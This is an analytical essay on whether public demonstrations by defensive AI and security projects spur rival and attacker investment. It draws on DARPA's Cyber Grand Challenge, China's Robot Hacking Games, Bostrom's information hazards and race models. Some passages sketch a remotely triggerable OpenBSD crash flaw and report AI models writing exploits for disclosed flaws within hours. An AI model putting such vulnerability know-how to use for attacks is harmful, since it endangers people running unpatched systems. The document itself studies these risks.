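# How Demonstrations by Defensive AI Projects Affect Frontier Investment and Attackers

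## What is a defensive feasibility demonstration, and why might it backfire?

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest meant to make software safer. Seven machines found and repaired flaws in programs without human help. A little over a year later, China held the first in a series of government-backed contests that followed the same pattern (Cary, 2021, *Robot Hacking Games*).

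A feasibility demonstration is a public result showing that a task can be done, whether or not anyone reveals the method. It is defensive when the people behind it want to prevent harm, for instance by getting flaws repaired or by persuading software owners that repairs are urgent. But because the result is public, military planners, AI companies, investors and criminals see it too, and some of them may fund, build or attempt things they otherwise would not have. This change in other people's behaviour is the demonstration effect. A defensive project backfires if its demonstration effect does more harm than the project prevents.

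The worry could apply to many fields, but most of the evidence comes from automated searches for software flaws. It therefore helps to know what happens between the discovery of a flaw and its repair.

### From flaw to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and some survive for decades. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe a 27-year-old vulnerability that the company's AI model found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw was in the code that handles acknowledgements, the messages one computer sends another to confirm which bytes it has received. OpenBSD checked that the end of the acknowledged range made sense but never checked the start. An attacker who sent a start value roughly two billion bytes out of place could make two contradictory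 comparisons both come out true, and the system would then try to write through a null pointer and crash. Anyone who understands this flaw knows both how to crash such machines remotely and which check the programmers left out.

According to Cary, what happens after a vulnerability is discovered depends on who discovered it. An attacker writes an exploit, a program or input that uses the vulnerability to do something the software's makers did not permit. A defender has to go through other people. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from a centre that helps finders and software makers deal with flaws, describes the usual process. The finder reports the flaw to the maker, or to a coordinator who passes the report along. The maker confirms that the flaw is real, ranks it against other pending work, and then writes and tests a patch, a change to the software that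 removes the vulnerability. The finder and maker then tell the public. Finally, the people who run the software install the patch, and their machines remain vulnerable until they do.

An attacker has fewer steps to complete than a defender, though they are not always easy. An input that only triggers a flaw, usually by crashing the program, is a proof of vulnerability. Turning it into an exploit that takes control of a machine can require much more skill. The same Anthropic team found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that let an attacker write a few bytes where none should go, but they thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

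Attackers have a time advantage both before and after a flaw is disclosed. Until a software maker learns of a flaw, it is a zero-day and has no patch. Once the maker announces the flaw and publishes a patch, attackers can use the announcement to find the flaw, and machines stay vulnerable until their owners install the patch. In a notice to the press before its 2016 final, DARPA (2016) said that going from first detection to a deployed fix could take over a year, and blamed this delay for a "permanent offensive advantage". Attackers have since gained the means to work faster. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. If owners don't install patches any sooner, defenders who find and disclose flaws faster will also give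 attackers more published flaws to work from.

### One capability, two uses

Automated vulnerability discovery is one of the clearest examples of a dual-use capability, meaning one that serves both attack and defence. Cary explains that the American and Chinese contests combine discovery, patching and exploitation because the three rely on similar techniques.

A developer who wants an AI model only to repair software may get one that is also good at attacking it, though it might still be possible to build a model that is good at repair and bad at attack. Anthropic briefly seemed to have such a model. In early 2026, the company wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and test results supported this. Given flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, the model produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. A month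 later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same experiment. They had not trained it specifically for this. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which they say made the model better at both patching and exploiting.

A dual-use tool can help one side more than the other. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic compare AI models to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. When fuzzers came into large-scale use, people worried that they would help attackers find more flaws, which they did. But fuzzing has since become a routine part of defence, and the researchers expect AI models to follow the same course. They expect defenders to be ahead in the long run, though attackers may be ahead in the short run if the leading AI companies release models carelessly. The precedent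 is encouraging but inexact, because a fuzzer only finds crashes and the attacker still has to do the skilled work of building an exploit, whereas Mythos Preview can do that work too. Anthropic also sells AI models, so it has reason to hope that defenders come out ahead.

### Direct contribution and signal

A defensive project can advance a dangerous capability directly, by producing methods, code and trained people that others then use. It can also advance it indirectly, by showing that the work succeeds. Other people can then decide it is worth funding and start their own programmes without seeing the original code.

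The Chinese contests drew a little on both the code from the DARPA contest and its demonstration of feasibility. Cary relays an account of one Chinese team that simply entered code published by a DARPA contest participant and lost, so the code's direct contribution was weak. Chinese policymakers had followed the American contest since 2014 as a guide to what China should develop, and for that they needed the result much more than the code.

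The distinction matters because a small budget limits a project's direct contribution but hardly limits its signal. DARPA reports in *CGC* that its prizes were $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. A contest of that size could scarcely affect a large field through its money alone.

Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI on training language models with human ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), made an argument of this kind in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He wrote that we should expect AI safety work to account for only a small part of progress in AI capabilities, since few people do it and they are not trying to speed anything up. A commenter replied by pointing to the signal sent by ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off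 a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. The two turned out to disagree less than they had thought. The commenter guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which made the $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that without the ChatGPT release, AI with general human-level abilities would arrive one to four weeks later.

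These figures are guesses from a comment thread, and ChatGPT was a commercial product, so they don't directly support any conclusion about security contests, but they do give a sense of scale. DARPA's $3.75 million in prizes is less than 0.002% of the lower investment figure, $200 billion. If a demonstration on that scale led onlookers to redirect 0.1% of such a sum, they would move $200 million, more than fifty times the prize money. A small budget therefore doesn't rule out a large effect on investment, though it would take evidence to show that any demonstration has had one.

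Christiano also argued that people had underestimated language models and would have found out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. So ChatGPT can't be credited with all the investment that came after it. The same reasoning applies to demonstrations generally, whose effects should be judged against what would have happened without them. If the same news was about to arrive from somewhere else, a demonstration may have done little more than bring investment forward by a few months. That can still matter, and Christiano himself, answering a different objection, insisted that doing things sooner matters a lot.

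### Idea hazards and attention hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for this problem. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The obvious kind involves detailed data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Two less obvious kinds are relevant to defensive demonstrations.

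An idea hazard is the risk created by spreading a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the nuclear bomb. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea of building a bomb from a fission reaction to work out the rest. He adds that even just demonstrating that a bomb is possible gives valuable information, and makes it more likely that someone else will try to build one and succeed. A government that knows a bomb has worked no longer has to worry about spending a fortune on something physically impossible.

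An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to something already known. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary must search for the most effective ones. If defenders constantly talk about viral attacks, they suggest to the adversary that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The better defenders are at focusing on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to the adversary.

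A public contest in automated hacking could create either hazard, depending on who is watching. An official who doubted that a machine could find and repair flaws unaided would learn that it can, so the hazard lies in the idea. A specialist who had used fuzzers for years would learn less about what is possible and perhaps more about what DARPA considers important. Silence is not automatically safe either. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable.

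This leaves open whether anyone should hold back. A hazard is a risk of harm, and *What are information hazards?*, Convergence Analysis' guide to Bostrom's terms, stresses that the harm may never occur. In the comments below the post, its author adds that information can be hazardous and still worth publishing if the benefits are large enough.

Bostrom's paper also argues that a country that invents a better weapon produces information its enemies can use. They observe the weapon, steal the plans or hear of the idea, and soon have it too. The leader may be able to stay a few steps ahead by continuing to invent, but Bostrom describes conditions under which this fails. If a country can keep secrets only about one generation beyond what its enemies already have, for example, introducing new generations faster does not lengthen its lead, and everyone reaches the more destructive weapons earlier.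 On this reasoning, a country already far superior in conventional arms might have done better not to rush to the fission bomb. The argument applies to software only if rivals learn from what the leader shows them.

### Protecting first

Differential technology development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002), arguing that people probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential but can affect how fast and in what order technologies arrive.

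The advice is easiest to follow when the protective technology is separate from the dangerous one. For example, one can promote vaccine research and try to delay biological weapons. This is harder with a machine that searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders can both use it. Bostrom judged developments that advance attack and defence equally to be neutral for security. He made an exception for those in the hands of a country one regards as responsible, which are an advantage to the extent that they widen its lead over potential enemies. Demonstration effects weaken that exception, because if the responsible country's success persuades others to begin, its lead may not widen.

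They also make the policy harder to carry out. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Differential technology development* that anyone using the approach must be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects and to influence its timing, and found that both are sometimes possible. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the journal version of the argument, keeps both conditions under a new name. A public demonstration requires an unusual kind of foresight, because the funder has to predict what a ministry in another country or a venture capital firm will conclude from watching the technology work. The funder also has little control over what either does next.

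The argument that defensive demonstrations backfire therefore rests on two claims. The first is that demonstrations redirect investment, meaning that they lead states, companies, investors or attackers to put money, staff or attention into a capability that they would otherwise have pursued later or not at all. Much of the interest is in frontier investment, which is the money, computing power and staff that leading AI companies, states and their backers devote to advancing a capability. The second claim is that the harm from this redirected effort can exceed the defensive payoff, which is the harm a project prevents by getting flaws fixed and prompting defenders to act.

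Evidence that demonstrations redirect money does not yet show that they do more harm than good. Some of the money that follows a demonstration goes to defence. Cary reports that after 2016 the winning team got a contract to run its system on US Defense Department computers, and other contestants sold theirs to security firms. A rival state may also spend heavily for years and still produce no attacks beyond those it would have managed anyway.

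## How does proof that something works change what others fund?

Anyone deciding whether to fund a risky project has to guess whether it will work. A public success by someone else changes that guess, and a simple model shows which funders change their decisions as a result.

### An investment threshold

Suppose an actor thinks a project will succeed with probability *p*. The project costs *c* whether or not it succeeds, and yields a prize worth *V* if it does. The expected gain is *pV* − *c*, so the actor invests if *pV* exceeds *c*. Now suppose *V* is 100 and a demonstration raises everyone's estimate of *p* from 0.2 to 0.9.

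| Cost (*c*) | Expected gain before | Expected gain after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +10 | +80 | Invests either way |
| 30 | −10 | +60 | Switches to investing |
| 95 | −75 | −5 | Stays out either way |

Only actors with costs between 20 and 90 change their decision. An intelligence agency that already employs skilled vulnerability researchers might resemble the first actor, and a small criminal group with none might resemble the last. The demonstration also doesn't change the decisions of actors who were already convinced. If the actor with a cost of 30 had put *p* at 0.9 from the start, it would have invested without the demonstration.

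Raising *p* from 0.2 to 0.9 takes strong evidence. By Bayes' rule, observers would have to believe the result was 36 times as likely if their own project can succeed as if it can't. Success in a contest on simplified software might be only four times as likely, which would raise *p* to 0.5 and change the decisions of actors with costs between 20 and 50. When a rich laboratory succeeds, a team with a tenth of its computing power learns less about its own chances than another rich laboratory does.

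The prize may also shrink if the first success captures most of a market and leaves less for latecomers. If *V* falls to 30, the actor with a cost of 30 expects to get back only 27, so it stays out even at *p* = 0.9. Similarly, when a demonstration in software security leads to patches, attackers gain less from looking for the flaws that defenders have removed. Finally, real investment is rarely all or nothing. An actor already in the field may expand after a demonstration, and each expansion is a new decision with its own cost and odds.

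### Four channels

A demonstration can affect investment through four channels. One is by changing beliefs, and another is by changing which target people choose. Attention hazards do harm through the choice of target. Suppose an attacker has ten equally promising places to look, one of which contains a flaw worth 100, and searching one place costs 15. Searching one at random has an expected gain of −5. If an announcement narrows the list to four places, including the one with the flaw, the expected gain rises to +10, even though the attacker has learned nothing about how to search.

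Published methods and tools lower the cost *c*, so they can bring in actors that belief alone would not. For the actor whose cost is 95, free code that cut it to 40 would raise the expected gain after the demonstration from −5 to +50.

Researchers who have built a working system also become attractive to other employers, and Bostrom lists headhunting among the ways firms acquire a competitor's knowledge. Investors put money into companies that seem to be ahead, and those companies can then afford projects they couldn't before. Investors can react before anyone has demonstrated anything. In late November 2026, Anthropic's stock price rose 15% amid rumours that its AI had broken an important encryption algorithm, according to Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. Anthropic then announced a theoretical weakness in a more specialised form of encryption, with no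 practical consequences for current security.

How many of these channels a demonstration opens depends on how much its makers disclose.

| Disclosure | Belief | Target | Cost | People and capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare announcement | Raises *p* | Points to a broad area | No change | Attracts investors |
| Cost figures | Help outsiders judge whether they could do it | Little | Correct estimates of *c* | Let funders set a budget |
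| Method | Makes the result more credible | Shows where and how to look | Lowers *c* for experts | Shows which skills to hire |
| Code | Lets others test the result | Shows what the tool can attack | Lowers *c* most, if others can run and adapt it | Reduces the need for specialists |

A joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 comes close to a bare announcement. Researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement named no algorithm, and the companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. It could still change beliefs, since every capable laboratory learned from it that AI models had found such weaknesses twice. It also pointed towards older algorithms as targets, because the companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and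 did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

Responses to an announcement may further narrow the list of algorithms that could be affected. Thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reports that Google and Mozilla announced that same week that they were moving away from P-256, a widely used cryptographic standard. An attacker could take this as a hint that P-256 is among the affected algorithms, though it doesn't confirm it.

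Better cost estimates can lead funders to invest more, as happened with the atomic bomb. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount that in 1939–40 scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, which was too wide a range for anyone to budget for the project. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast how long the work would take, and it increased funding drastically. These were internal estimates, so they don't show the effect of a public demonstration, but a rival could make the same calculations from published figures. Cost figures can also lead an actor to drop a project, for example if it had guessed a cost of 30 and learns that the true figure is 95.

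How much published methods and code help depends largely on what the recipient already has. OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* found that Google's sister company DeepMind had produced a better model seven months later, but that 23 months passed before Meta became the first to openly release one as good. A well-funded laboratory could make good use of the paper, but people without the means to train such a model had to wait for someone to release one. Code is also useful only to people who can adapt it, as the Chinese team found when it entered a DARPA contestant's published code and lost.

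### Waiting for someone else to pay

The threshold model assumes that a demonstration takes place, but someone has to pay for it, and each funder would rather learn from a demonstration that someone else paid for. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyzes what happens when several players are in this position.

In their model, each player keeps dividing its effort between a safe option with a known return and a risky option that is either good for everyone or worthless for everyone. The risky option produces successes at random times if it is good and none if it is worthless. All players see what the others try and how it turns out. Their examples include health authorities deciding how many patients should get a new drug and oil companies deciding whether to drill at an unexplored site.

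As long as nobody succeeds, the players gradually lose hope in the risky option, and they lose it faster the more they try it. A single success by any player makes everyone certain that the option works, because a worthless option could not have produced a success. All players then switch to the risky option at once, which is a pure demonstration effect.

Before that first success, the players have reason to hold back, because a player who tries the risky option gives up the safe return, while everyone gets the information it produces. A player who cared only about immediate returns would try the risky option if *p* exceeded the safe return divided by the return on a good risky option. This is the same rule as comparing *p* with *c*/*V*. A player who looks ahead will keep trying at lower values of *p*, since a success would bring returns for years.

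Free-riding can make players give up too early. Suppose the safe option pays 30 a year, and a good risky option pays 100 a year on average, with each player having one success every ten years on average. Players discount the future at 10% a year. A short-sighted player stops trying the risky option when *p* falls to 0.3. By the formulas of Keller and colleagues, a single far-sighted player stops at about 0.18, and five players acting in their common interest stop at about 0.07. But five self-interested players all following the same strategy also stop at about 0.18. Starting from *p* = 0.5, they give up after about 15 player-years without a success, when they would do better as a group to continue for about 26. Adding more self-interested players would not change the total of 15.

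Players can do better by taking turns in ever smaller steps, so that nobody is the last to contribute. They can then get close to the right amount of experimentation, though too slowly. Talking to each other doesn't necessarily help. In a similar game with public results, Heidhues, Rady and Strack found in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* that players stop at the single-player threshold even if they can coordinate through a mediator.

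A public agency that pays for a demonstration can therefore produce a success that nobody else was willing to finance. The effect should be largest if the others had given up, with *p* below 0.18, because they might otherwise not have learned for a long time that success was possible. If several players were still trying hard, one of them might have succeeded soon anyway, and the agency would mostly have made the success come earlier.

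If one success is assumed to settle everything, no player tries harder in order to encourage the others, because after a success that player has nothing more to learn from their results. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, instead assume that a poor risky option also produces successes, but less often. One success is then encouraging but not conclusive, so a player who experiments first can benefit from getting others to experiment and learning from their results. They found this encouragement effect in every equilibrium of the kind they studied. Most demonstrations of automated vulnerability discovery are probably closer to this version, because success in a contest leaves some doubt about how the system would perform on ordinary software.

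Both models leave out rivalry. Health authorities are better off when a drug is shown to work in another country, but a state that learns of a rival's new weapon has gained information and may also have become less safe.

### Races in which rivals can see each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's level of precautions. Otherwise, everyone suffers a disaster. Unlike the players in the experimentation models, the teams mind losing. The paper calls this enmity, and at its maximum of 1, a rival's success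 is as bad for a team as a disaster.

The risk of disaster can rise when teams learn more about one another. For two teams with maximum enmity and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too.

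The paper's summary concludes that information increases the danger, which is always true compared with complete ignorance, but making private information public can reduce the risk. When enmity and maximum capability are both lowered to 0.5, for example, the risk is 78% with private information and 67% with public information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues made the model less deterministic, so the better-performing of two competing states doesn't always win. How often it wins depends on what they call decisiveness. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 98% of the time if it is 20. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, public information becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of 6, where the same lead would win about 77% of the time. When a small lead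 almost guarantees victory, two states that can see they are close both cut precautions. When luck matters more, they gain little by cutting precautions, and a state that can see it is far behind has little reason not to be careful.

They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end, so by their account the same disclosure could be reassuring early on but dangerous later.

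Their historical cases fit this pattern, though not always exactly. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 as a public demonstration between close rivals. President Eisenhower had not hurried the American satellite programme, but he made it a priority after the launch, and the US had a satellite in orbit by January. Also in October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", a bluff meant to convince the Americans that they could not catch up. The Americans believed they were behind and built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and built six weapons without setting off a race.

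Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race by giving credible proof of its capabilities. This is hard to test because Sputnik and the missile boast came from the same country in the same month, which makes it difficult to separate the American responses to them. Still, the boast shows that a claim without a demonstration can lead to a great deal of spending if the audience is already worried.

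Neither race model covers whether a demonstration brings in new competitors. Armstrong and colleagues fix the number of teams in advance. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix both the competitors and their budgets, and say that a model in which states choose how much to spend has yet to be built. They remark, citing earlier work, that even a proof of concept could increase competition, but this isn't a result of their model. They also measure the danger of an accident that harms everyone, whereas the main worry about vulnerability discovery is deliberate attack.

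The threshold model can explain how a demonstration brings in another team. If a third team joins the two in the example above, with maximum enmity and public capabilities, the risk rises from 42% to 53% under Armstrong and colleagues' formula. This assumes that the third team's capability is drawn from the same range as the others', but a team that needed a demonstration to convince it may well start behind.

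### Did the demonstration cause the investment?

Spending often rises after a demonstration for unrelated reasons. Three tests help show whether the demonstration contributed to the increase: whether it came first, whether the investors say it influenced them, and whether other causes were enough to explain the increase.

For the first test, the important date is when someone decided to invest, which may be long before the public hears about it. The US could not have designed a satellite from nothing in the few months after Sputnik. Its programme was already running, and the decision to speed it up came after Sputnik. DeepMind's seven-month gap after GPT-3 is ambiguous in the same way, because the company may already have been working on a large model.

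Observers can also learn of a result before its official announcement. In the timeline compiled by thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced their move away from P-256 on 3 December 2026, two days before OpenAI and Anthropic published their joint statement, so the statement can't have prompted the move. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already told the US government, whose 2 December warning referred to their discoveries. The discoveries may therefore still have influenced Google and Mozilla.

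Investors' own statements of their reasons are the most direct evidence, preferably statements made at the time. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of an atomic bomb seriously, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. This is good evidence that belief in a rival's progress mattered to him, but he was speaking with hindsight and only about his own part, and the government had its own reasons. Officials who want a larger budget also have an incentive to exaggerate a rival's achievement. Criminals and the people running secret programmes seldom explain their decisions, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

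The last test is to ask what would have happened without the demonstration. The Manhattan Project grew after scientists had narrowed their estimates, but by then the US was also at war and afraid of a German bomb. Anthropic's stock price rose while rumours about encryption were spreading, and investors may have been reacting to other news as well. In the threshold model, this means checking whether *pV* already exceeded *c*, or soon would have for some other reason.

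OpenAI and Anthropic rely on this kind of argument. They note that American laboratories are not the only ones, and they cite cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But the companies have an interest in believing this.

A demonstration can't have caused an investment that was decided on before anyone could have known about it, but it may have caused a later one even if the investors never said so. Whether the investment would have happened without the demonstration seldom has a yes or no answer. The most useful answer is usually an estimate of how much sooner the money arrived because of the demonstration, or how much more of it there was.

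## Did the Cyber Grand Challenge lead China to build its own programme?

DARPA wanted others to take up what it had shown in the Cyber Grand Challenge. Mike Walker, who ran the contest, described it as "lighting a spark". DARPA (2016) released all the code that the machines produced in the final, partly to encourage "parallel competition". China soon had competitions of its own. Whether the American contest caused them depends on what it proved, how Chinese officials interpreted it, and what other reasons China had to hold them.

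### Seven machines on simplified software

Of the 104 teams that registered in 2014, 28 reached the qualifying round, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event*. Each team built a cyber reasoning system to find, exploit and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The qualifying round tested these systems on about 130 previously unseen programs. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) report in *Mechanical Phish* that their system crashed 42 of the programs and prevented crashes in 49. That put their team, Shellphish, among the seven finalists and earned it $750,000. It won another $750,000 for coming third in the final.

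All the programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA made for the contest. Programs use system calls to get services such as memory or network access from the operating system. Linux has more than 300 system calls, but DECREE had only seven. Having so few spared the teams a lot of work, because almost every team used symbolic execution, a technique that treats a program's inputs as unknowns and works out which values lead to which parts of the code. A team that uses it has to model what every system call does. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compare the contest to DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, which took place in a desert. The hacking machines would have struggled with ordinary software, as those cars would have in a city.

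For the final, DARPA gave each team 64 servers and allowed no human intervention. Crashing a program no longer counted as a successful attack, so the machines had to write working exploits, which an automated referee checked. fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, pieced together the scoring rule from DARPA's documents. In each round, a machine's score for each program was

100 × availability × security × evaluation.

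Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch slowed the program down or broke one of its functions. Security was 2 if no rival could exploit the program and could fall to 1 if rivals succeeded. Evaluation rose from 1 towards 2 as the machine exploited more of its rivals' copies. A perfect machine would therefore earn 400 points per program. A machine that did nothing would earn 200 for a program nobody could exploit and 100 for one that somebody could. A machine that attacked no one and installed a clumsy patch that cut availability to 0.6 would earn 120 for a program nobody could exploit, 80 fewer than if it had done nothing.

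Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won with 270,042 points over 96 rounds, even though it took too long to receive data and did nothing for about the last 30. From DARPA's data, fuzyll calculated that a machine that did nothing all day would have come third with 258,500 points, less than 5% behind Mayhem. This estimate may be too high, since some exploits that failed against patched programs might have worked against unpatched ones.

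DEF CON, a hacking conference held alongside the final, then invited Mayhem to play in its own contest against 14 human teams. Walker said anything better than last place would be shocking. Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, according to LegitBS (2016), which ran the contest. The lowest-placed human team had 73,368 and the winners had 113,555. But Cary reports that Mayhem was ahead of two human teams for part of the first ten hours.

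An observer who knew all this had good evidence that one machine could do the whole job unaided on simplified software, but only weak evidence that it could do so on the software people use.

### How the result reached Chinese policymakers

Chinese policymakers were following the contest by 2014, before it had produced any results, and policy publications and industry magazines stressed its importance. Bostrom's term "attention hazard" fits this early stage better than "idea hazard", because DARPA's choice of subject was informative even without results.

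Technical details also spread quickly. On 24 September 2016, seven weeks after the final, the Chinese-language slides *Rise of the Machines* (Song Fangrui, 2016) described the contest and the design of Shellphish's machine.

In Cary's account, Xu Guibao used the result to argue that China should speed up the development of robots that could repair, attack and defend software on their own. Xu was a senior manager at a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and had been the lead author of a 2015 government plan for AI. In a 2017 article, he presented American work on automated attack and defence as an inspiration for China's "cyber powerhouse" strategy, named after a goal that Xi Jinping had set in 2014. He called Mayhem's short-lived lead over human teams the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity", after the DeepMind program that had beaten the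 Go champion Lee Sedol in early 2016.

The comparison was generous to Mayhem, which came last, whereas AlphaGo won its match. AlphaGo also used machine learning, which Cary says none of the machines in the American or Chinese contests did. Xu was not alone in stressing the best part of Mayhem's performance. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Cyberspace Security Defense* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Chinese Academy of Engineering, says that Mayhem at one point overtook two human teams and that it opened a new phase of automated attack and defence, but does not mention where it finished. If foreign experts mainly report the high point of a demonstration, it can raise their governments' hopes more than the full result justifies.

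Some of the interest was in the technology itself. CyberScoop's *Huawei tried to acquire technology from the winners* reports that a representative of the Chinese company phoned and emailed some of the people behind the American machines. ForAllSecure ignored the approach, and another researcher said that his contact "really went nowhere". Huawei also downloaded Shellphish's code-analysis framework, which it could do without the team's agreement because the framework was online for anyone to use. China was probably not the only country interested. CyberScoop's *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner will now be used* reports that a handful of foreign military organisations had approached ForAllSecure, and that its chief executive, David Brumley, said he had turned them down.

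### The Robot Hacking Games

The first Robot Hacking Game took place in Wuhan in September 2017. Its teams decorated their server racks with the same combination of lights, coloured trim and logos that DARPA's finalists had used. The tasks were the same as in DARPA's contest, though the scoring was different. The supervisors were the Ministry of Education, the Central Cyberspace Administration and a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, which runs some of China's state hacking.

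Only three of the 22 teams came from abroad, and organisers later dropped the international part. The National University of Defense Technology, a military academy, won. Cary says it beat a finalist from DARPA's contest, but according to an endnote, he identified that finalist largely from the CV of a professor at the University of California, Riverside. His story of the Chinese team that lost with copied American code comes from an anonymous source.

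By 2021 China had held at least seven of these contests, or at least a dozen counting preliminary rounds. The armed forces had also moved from competing in the contests to managing them. In 2019 the People's Liberation Army (PLA) Information Engineering University helped oversee a contest for college students. The university belongs to the part of the PLA responsible for military hacking, so Cary suspects it was looking for recruits. In 2021 a laboratory that he traces to the PLA's weapons development department ran a contest in which machines assisted teams of people. By then DARPA was funding research on similar ways of combining people and machines.

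China's investment is hard to measure. Winners received about $50,000, compared with about $250,000 in private contests, because the government limited prizes at events in which its own bodies took part. Cary argues that universities and companies competed anyway because staying out would have put them out of step with the Party. Labour is a better measure of investment than prize money. Shellphish needed about three person-years to build its machine. If the 19 Chinese teams at the first contest, in Wuhan, each did as much, they put in about 57 person-years. That is a small effort for a large country, but the estimate excludes any secret work by the intelligence services and the military.

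### Was the American contest the cause?

The Cyber Grand Challenge came early enough to have prompted a Chinese programme. Shellphish built most of its machine in the last three months before DARPA's final, so Chinese teams had plenty of time to start after seeing the result. CyberScoop reported that China held a contest between machines in January 2017, with the emphasis on attack. Cary dates the first Robot Hacking Game to September 2017, so either CyberScoop got the month wrong or it was describing an event that Cary did not count. The date matters because WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017 and alarmed Chinese policymakers, can't have prompted a contest in January. It could have added urgency to one in September, but the organisers would have had only four months to prepare.

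The statements of motive are unusually clear for a subject that governments rarely discuss. Xu named the American work as his inspiration in a published article, and a person familiar with the planning of the contest CyberScoop described said DARPA's contest had inspired it. Xu's influence on policy is harder to establish. Cary says the Party took up Xu's recommendations in its 2017 national AI plan, but the line Cary quotes only calls for more research into AI for cybersecurity. The plan also came out around the same time as Xu's article, so its drafters may have reached the same view independently. The government's action plan for 2018–2020 specifically listed vulnerability discovery, but it came out after the first contest.

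Other causes could explain much of China's interest in the technology. AlphaGo had drawn attention to AI everywhere, and Xi's goal gave officials a reason to fund almost anything that might strengthen China in cyberspace. Security companies also had commercial reasons to automate the search for software flaws, and programmers were already using fuzzers for part of it.

These causes do less to explain why China held contests between machines. The Atlantic Council's *China Cybersecurity Technology & Innovation* notes that hacking competitions help Chinese ministries and the military spot talent, but ordinary competitions between people do that too. South China Morning Post's *China discourages its hackers from foreign competitions so they don't help others* describes another motive for holding contests at home: Chinese teams abroad were helping companies such as Apple and Microsoft fix their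 products. This may have encouraged the later contests, but the article dates from 2018, after the first Robot Hacking Game, which had welcomed foreign teams.

The Chinese contests therefore very probably took their format from the Cyber Grand Challenge, which was probably also the main reason they began in 2017. The case that it led China to pursue automated vulnerability discovery at all is much weaker. China had skilled hackers and a political commitment to cyber power, so it may already have been above the investment threshold. Its copying of DARPA's format shows that the demonstration influenced how China spent its money, but is weak evidence that China spent more as a result.

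### What the United States gained

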